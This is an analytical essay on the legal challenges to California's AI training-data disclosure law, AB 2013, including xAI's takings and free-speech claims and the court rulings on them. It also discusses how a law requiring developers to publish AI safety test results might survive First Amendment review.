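California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any generative AI system available to Californians. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (which developers can give as a general range), whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data.

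The duty took effect in January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022. It has no minimum company size, though it exempts some security, aviation and military systems. AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

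AB 2013 is almost the reverse of section 10(d), because it requires developers to disclose part of how they make a model but nothing about the model's effects. It also gives developers no general right to redact trade secrets.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary the next day that it said revealed no secrets. It then asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The company argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its cleaning methods were all trade secrets. A competitor that learned of a useful source could acquire the same data. For example, most developers of a legal AI might train on court websites, while one gained an advantage from a less obvious collection. xAI said it made employees sign confidentiality agreements and limited who could see the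 data and for how long.

xAI argued that publication would be an automatic taking under *Cedar Point* because it would end the secrecy completely. It also argued that AB 2013 failed the *Penn Central* test, that competitors would benefit more than the public, and that California offered no compensation. A state could weaken the last objection by creating a procedure for developers to claim compensation for their losses.

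xAI said it began investing in early 2023, before the bill was introduced in January 2024. That is a good argument for Grok-1, which it released in November 2023. It is weaker for Grok-2, released in August 2024 while the bill was before the legislature, and weaker still for Grok-3 and Grok-4, released in 2025 after the governor had signed it. Some of the data behind the later models may be older, but xAI chose to release those models in California knowing that the disclosure duty was coming. xAI anticipated this objection and argued that a state can't avoid paying for property just by redefining it, citing Supreme Court decisions from 2017 and 2023.

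Parts of xAI's motion would help a state defend a law on safety tests. The company told the court that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about its training data, and that reports from developers or outside testers are more useful to them. It also complained that AB 2013 doesn't make developers warn the public about dangers. A law requiring developers to publish evaluation results would address both objections. xAI could still object to publishing its test methods, but it would have trouble arguing that the results are useless to the public.

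### Why the takings claim was too abstract

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to block California's AB 2013. He agreed that xAI had the right to sue, because it didn't want to disclose more than it already had and the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law. But he found the company unlikely to win its takings claim as presented.

Judge Bernal accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But xAI had mostly described the industry rather than itself. It conceded in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).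 Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing "generalizations and hypotheticals."

California therefore won this part of the case because xAI's complaint was too vague. The ruling would give a state little protection against a developer that identified a particular biology test, showed that it had cost $5 million, and explained why nobody else could easily rebuild it. The developer could ask to file those details under seal. To defend that case, a state would need a stronger argument, such as that its law lets developers keep test questions secret while they are still in use.

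### How courts review compelled speech

xAI came closer to winning on speech. The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak, and this includes facts it would prefer to keep quiet. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts test disclosure laws in one of three ways:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the normal test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The government needs a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. Few laws pass.
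- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, which is speech connected to a sale or other transaction. Under the *Central Hudson* decision, the government needs a substantial interest. The law must directly advance it and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The duty must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

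Which test a court applies often decides the case, and judges have become less willing to apply the lenient one, *Zauderer* review. In 2018, the Supreme Court considered a California law that made pregnancy centers tell women about state services, including abortion. The Court refused to use *Zauderer* because abortion was controversial. Companies have since tried to extend that reasoning to many less political subjects.

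*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows the First Amendment risk to an AI disclosure law. California had ordered social media companies to report how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other disputed categories, along with statistics on the posts they had flagged, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and held that the reporting rule probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take a position on politically charged subjects in categories the state had chosen. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges suggested a state could still make companies disclose the moderation policies they already had.

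The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. That law is uncomfortably similar to SB 53, which makes developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But the children's law required companies to judge which content was harmful, and testing whether a model can break into a server doesn't require judging anyone's opinions.

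Pesticide law largely avoids the compelled-speech problem because EPA, rather than the manufacturer, releases the studies. Someone who reads a rat study in the agency's files would not think the manufacturer had volunteered it. By contrast, California required companies to put cancer warnings on some products containing glyphosate, and courts struck down the requirement because scientists disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer. It can therefore be much easier for a government to publish a company's tumor data than to make the company announce that its product may cause tumors.

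An AI law could similarly require developers to send their results to an agency, which would then publish them. This might help the law survive, but it wouldn't guarantee lenient review. The social media companies in *X Corp.* sent their reports to the state, and the court still applied strict scrutiny.

### The judge's "distinct possibility"

Bernal began with strict scrutiny because AB 2013 makes developers speak directly to the public. He then decided that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between AI models. Someone picking a model for medical work might want to know whether it was trained on medical data.

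xAI had argued that California really wanted to expose bias in training data and so influence what models say. The judge found no sign of this in the statute. The phrase xAI quoted about biased data had come from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, not from a legislator.

Bernal seemed inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial. But the Supreme Court has mostly applied *Zauderer* to misleading advertising, so he used intermediate scrutiny instead. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries.

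Even so, the judge found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim. A fuller record might show that high-level summaries do little for consumers, or that California could have asked for less. Satisfying people's curiosity isn't usually enough reason to compel speech. But to get an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and it hadn't, so AB 2013 stayed in force.

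The judge also rejected, for now, xAI's argument that the law was too vague to follow. xAI had objected that the law did not define "dataset" or specify whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

### The appeal

xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceXAI, took the case to the Ninth Circuit. It wants strict scrutiny, and says that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what data to collect. California says the summaries are ordinary product facts and that xAI still hasn't identified a particular secret it would have to publish.

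The judges heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by November 28. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and Bernal has paused his proceedings until it rules.

Forrest's question is the best argument for the company. Almost any fact about a product could help some customer, so a state that can require companies to disclose every useful fact can require them to disclose nearly everything. The problem is worse under AB 2013 because its 12 topics are only a minimum. A law on safety tests could set a clearer limit by listing exactly what developers must publish and restricting the list to what a model does, how the developer tested it, and how well its safeguards held.

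California's supporters reply that strict scrutiny would protect companies at the expense of the people who use their products. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting California, though as a defender of free speech it might have been expected to side with xAI. It argued that AI companies control most of the information about their systems, and that courts should be more lenient with laws that give the public accurate facts about commercial products (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

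Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies better grounds to sue. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich warns that repeated requests for injunctions could make disclosure rules stop and start unpredictably. Rashkovich, whose organization, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also supports California, thinks the state will probably win. But if xAI wins on broad First Amendment grounds, the decision could threaten SB 53 and encourage challenges to the New York and Illinois laws. Federal courts in those two states belong to other circuits, so the decision wouldn't bind them, but their judges might find it persuasive.

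### Test results and opinions about risk

Nine days before the xAI argument, a different Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which may matter more for safety data. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws, one requiring large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and the other requiring them to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

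The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these reports as commercial speech because emissions can matter to investors, and compared them to product warnings. The court found that the requirement probably passed intermediate scrutiny, so it didn't decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied (WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026)).

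The climate risk reports probably failed because companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their plans. The court saw these as subjective judgments on a contested political subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). A duty to report emissions from suppliers and customers also probably failed, because it concerned other people's conduct and companies would often have to rely on estimates.

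An evaluation result resembles an emissions figure. If a developer reports that its model completed 15 of 21 tasks with the filters off, it is stating a fact about its own product. An estimate of the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe looks more like a climate risk report.

| What the law makes the developer publish | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, sample sizes and safeguard settings | A company's own emissions | Probably survives |
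| The danger threshold the developer actually used | Existing moderation policies in *X Corp.* | Probably survives |
| What its own agent did during an incident | A company's own emissions | Probably survives |
| All harm done by customers using the model | Suppliers' and customers' emissions | Uncertain |
| A forecast of catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports | At serious risk |
| A statement that the model is dangerous | Glyphosate warnings | Probably fails if experts disagree |

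These comparisons are approximate. Developers might argue that dangerous capabilities are now a political subject, so even a test score is controversial. A state would also have to show that safety results are connected to a transaction. A hospital choosing a model has an obvious interest in how often the model's safeguards fail. It has less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Investors might care, though, because an accident could ruin the developer. A state could describe its law as protecting customers and investors as well as the public, but it should be able to show that this is true.

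Section 10(d) of the pesticide law covers the "significance" of a test as well as its results, and borrowing that word for an AI law could cause trouble in court. EPA can release whatever a company has already written about significance, but an AI law that required developers to write a new assessment would compel them to give an opinion. It would be safer to require developers to disclose what they concluded when they decided to release the model, and the standard they applied, because those are facts about a past decision, even if the decision was mistaken.

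By the same logic, SB 53's requirement to summarize assessments of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to challenge than a requirement to publish test results would be. The state could argue that developers need only summarize what they have already concluded, but a challenger could point out that SB 53 also requires them to make the assessments.

### The evidence a state would need

California defended its emissions rule with studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report them. The judges accepted this evidence, but they rejected the state's argument that companies were misleading the public about their climate record, because the evidence in the case didn't support it.

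A state defending an AI disclosure law would have less evidence to offer. Outside scientists have plausibly influenced decisions on only two pesticides by using disclosed studies, and there is no comparable research on what publishing AI evaluations achieves. SecureBio's private report of a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to fix it before release, which is good evidence for outside testing but much weaker evidence for publication. Legislators should collect better examples before they pass a law, rather than leave the state's lawyers to find them afterward.

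The law would also need to avoid demanding more than the state needs. Letting developers withhold dangerous instructions and test questions still in use would make it harder to argue that the law goes too far, which would help against speech claims as well as property claims. The business groups argued that California should have estimated emissions itself, and the court rejected that argument for companies' own emissions. A developer might similarly argue that the government should run its own tests. The state could reply that government testers can't discover which safeguards failed during development, or what happened in tests on versions that no longer exist.

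An AI disclosure law should put the duty to report facts and the duty to give opinions in separate sections. The Ninth Circuit sent the emissions law back to the trial court to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without the rule on suppliers and customers. If it can't, the court could block the whole law, including the reporting requirements that passed review. A legislature can make that outcome less likely by stating that the duty to publish test results stands even if a court strikes down the duty to assess risk.
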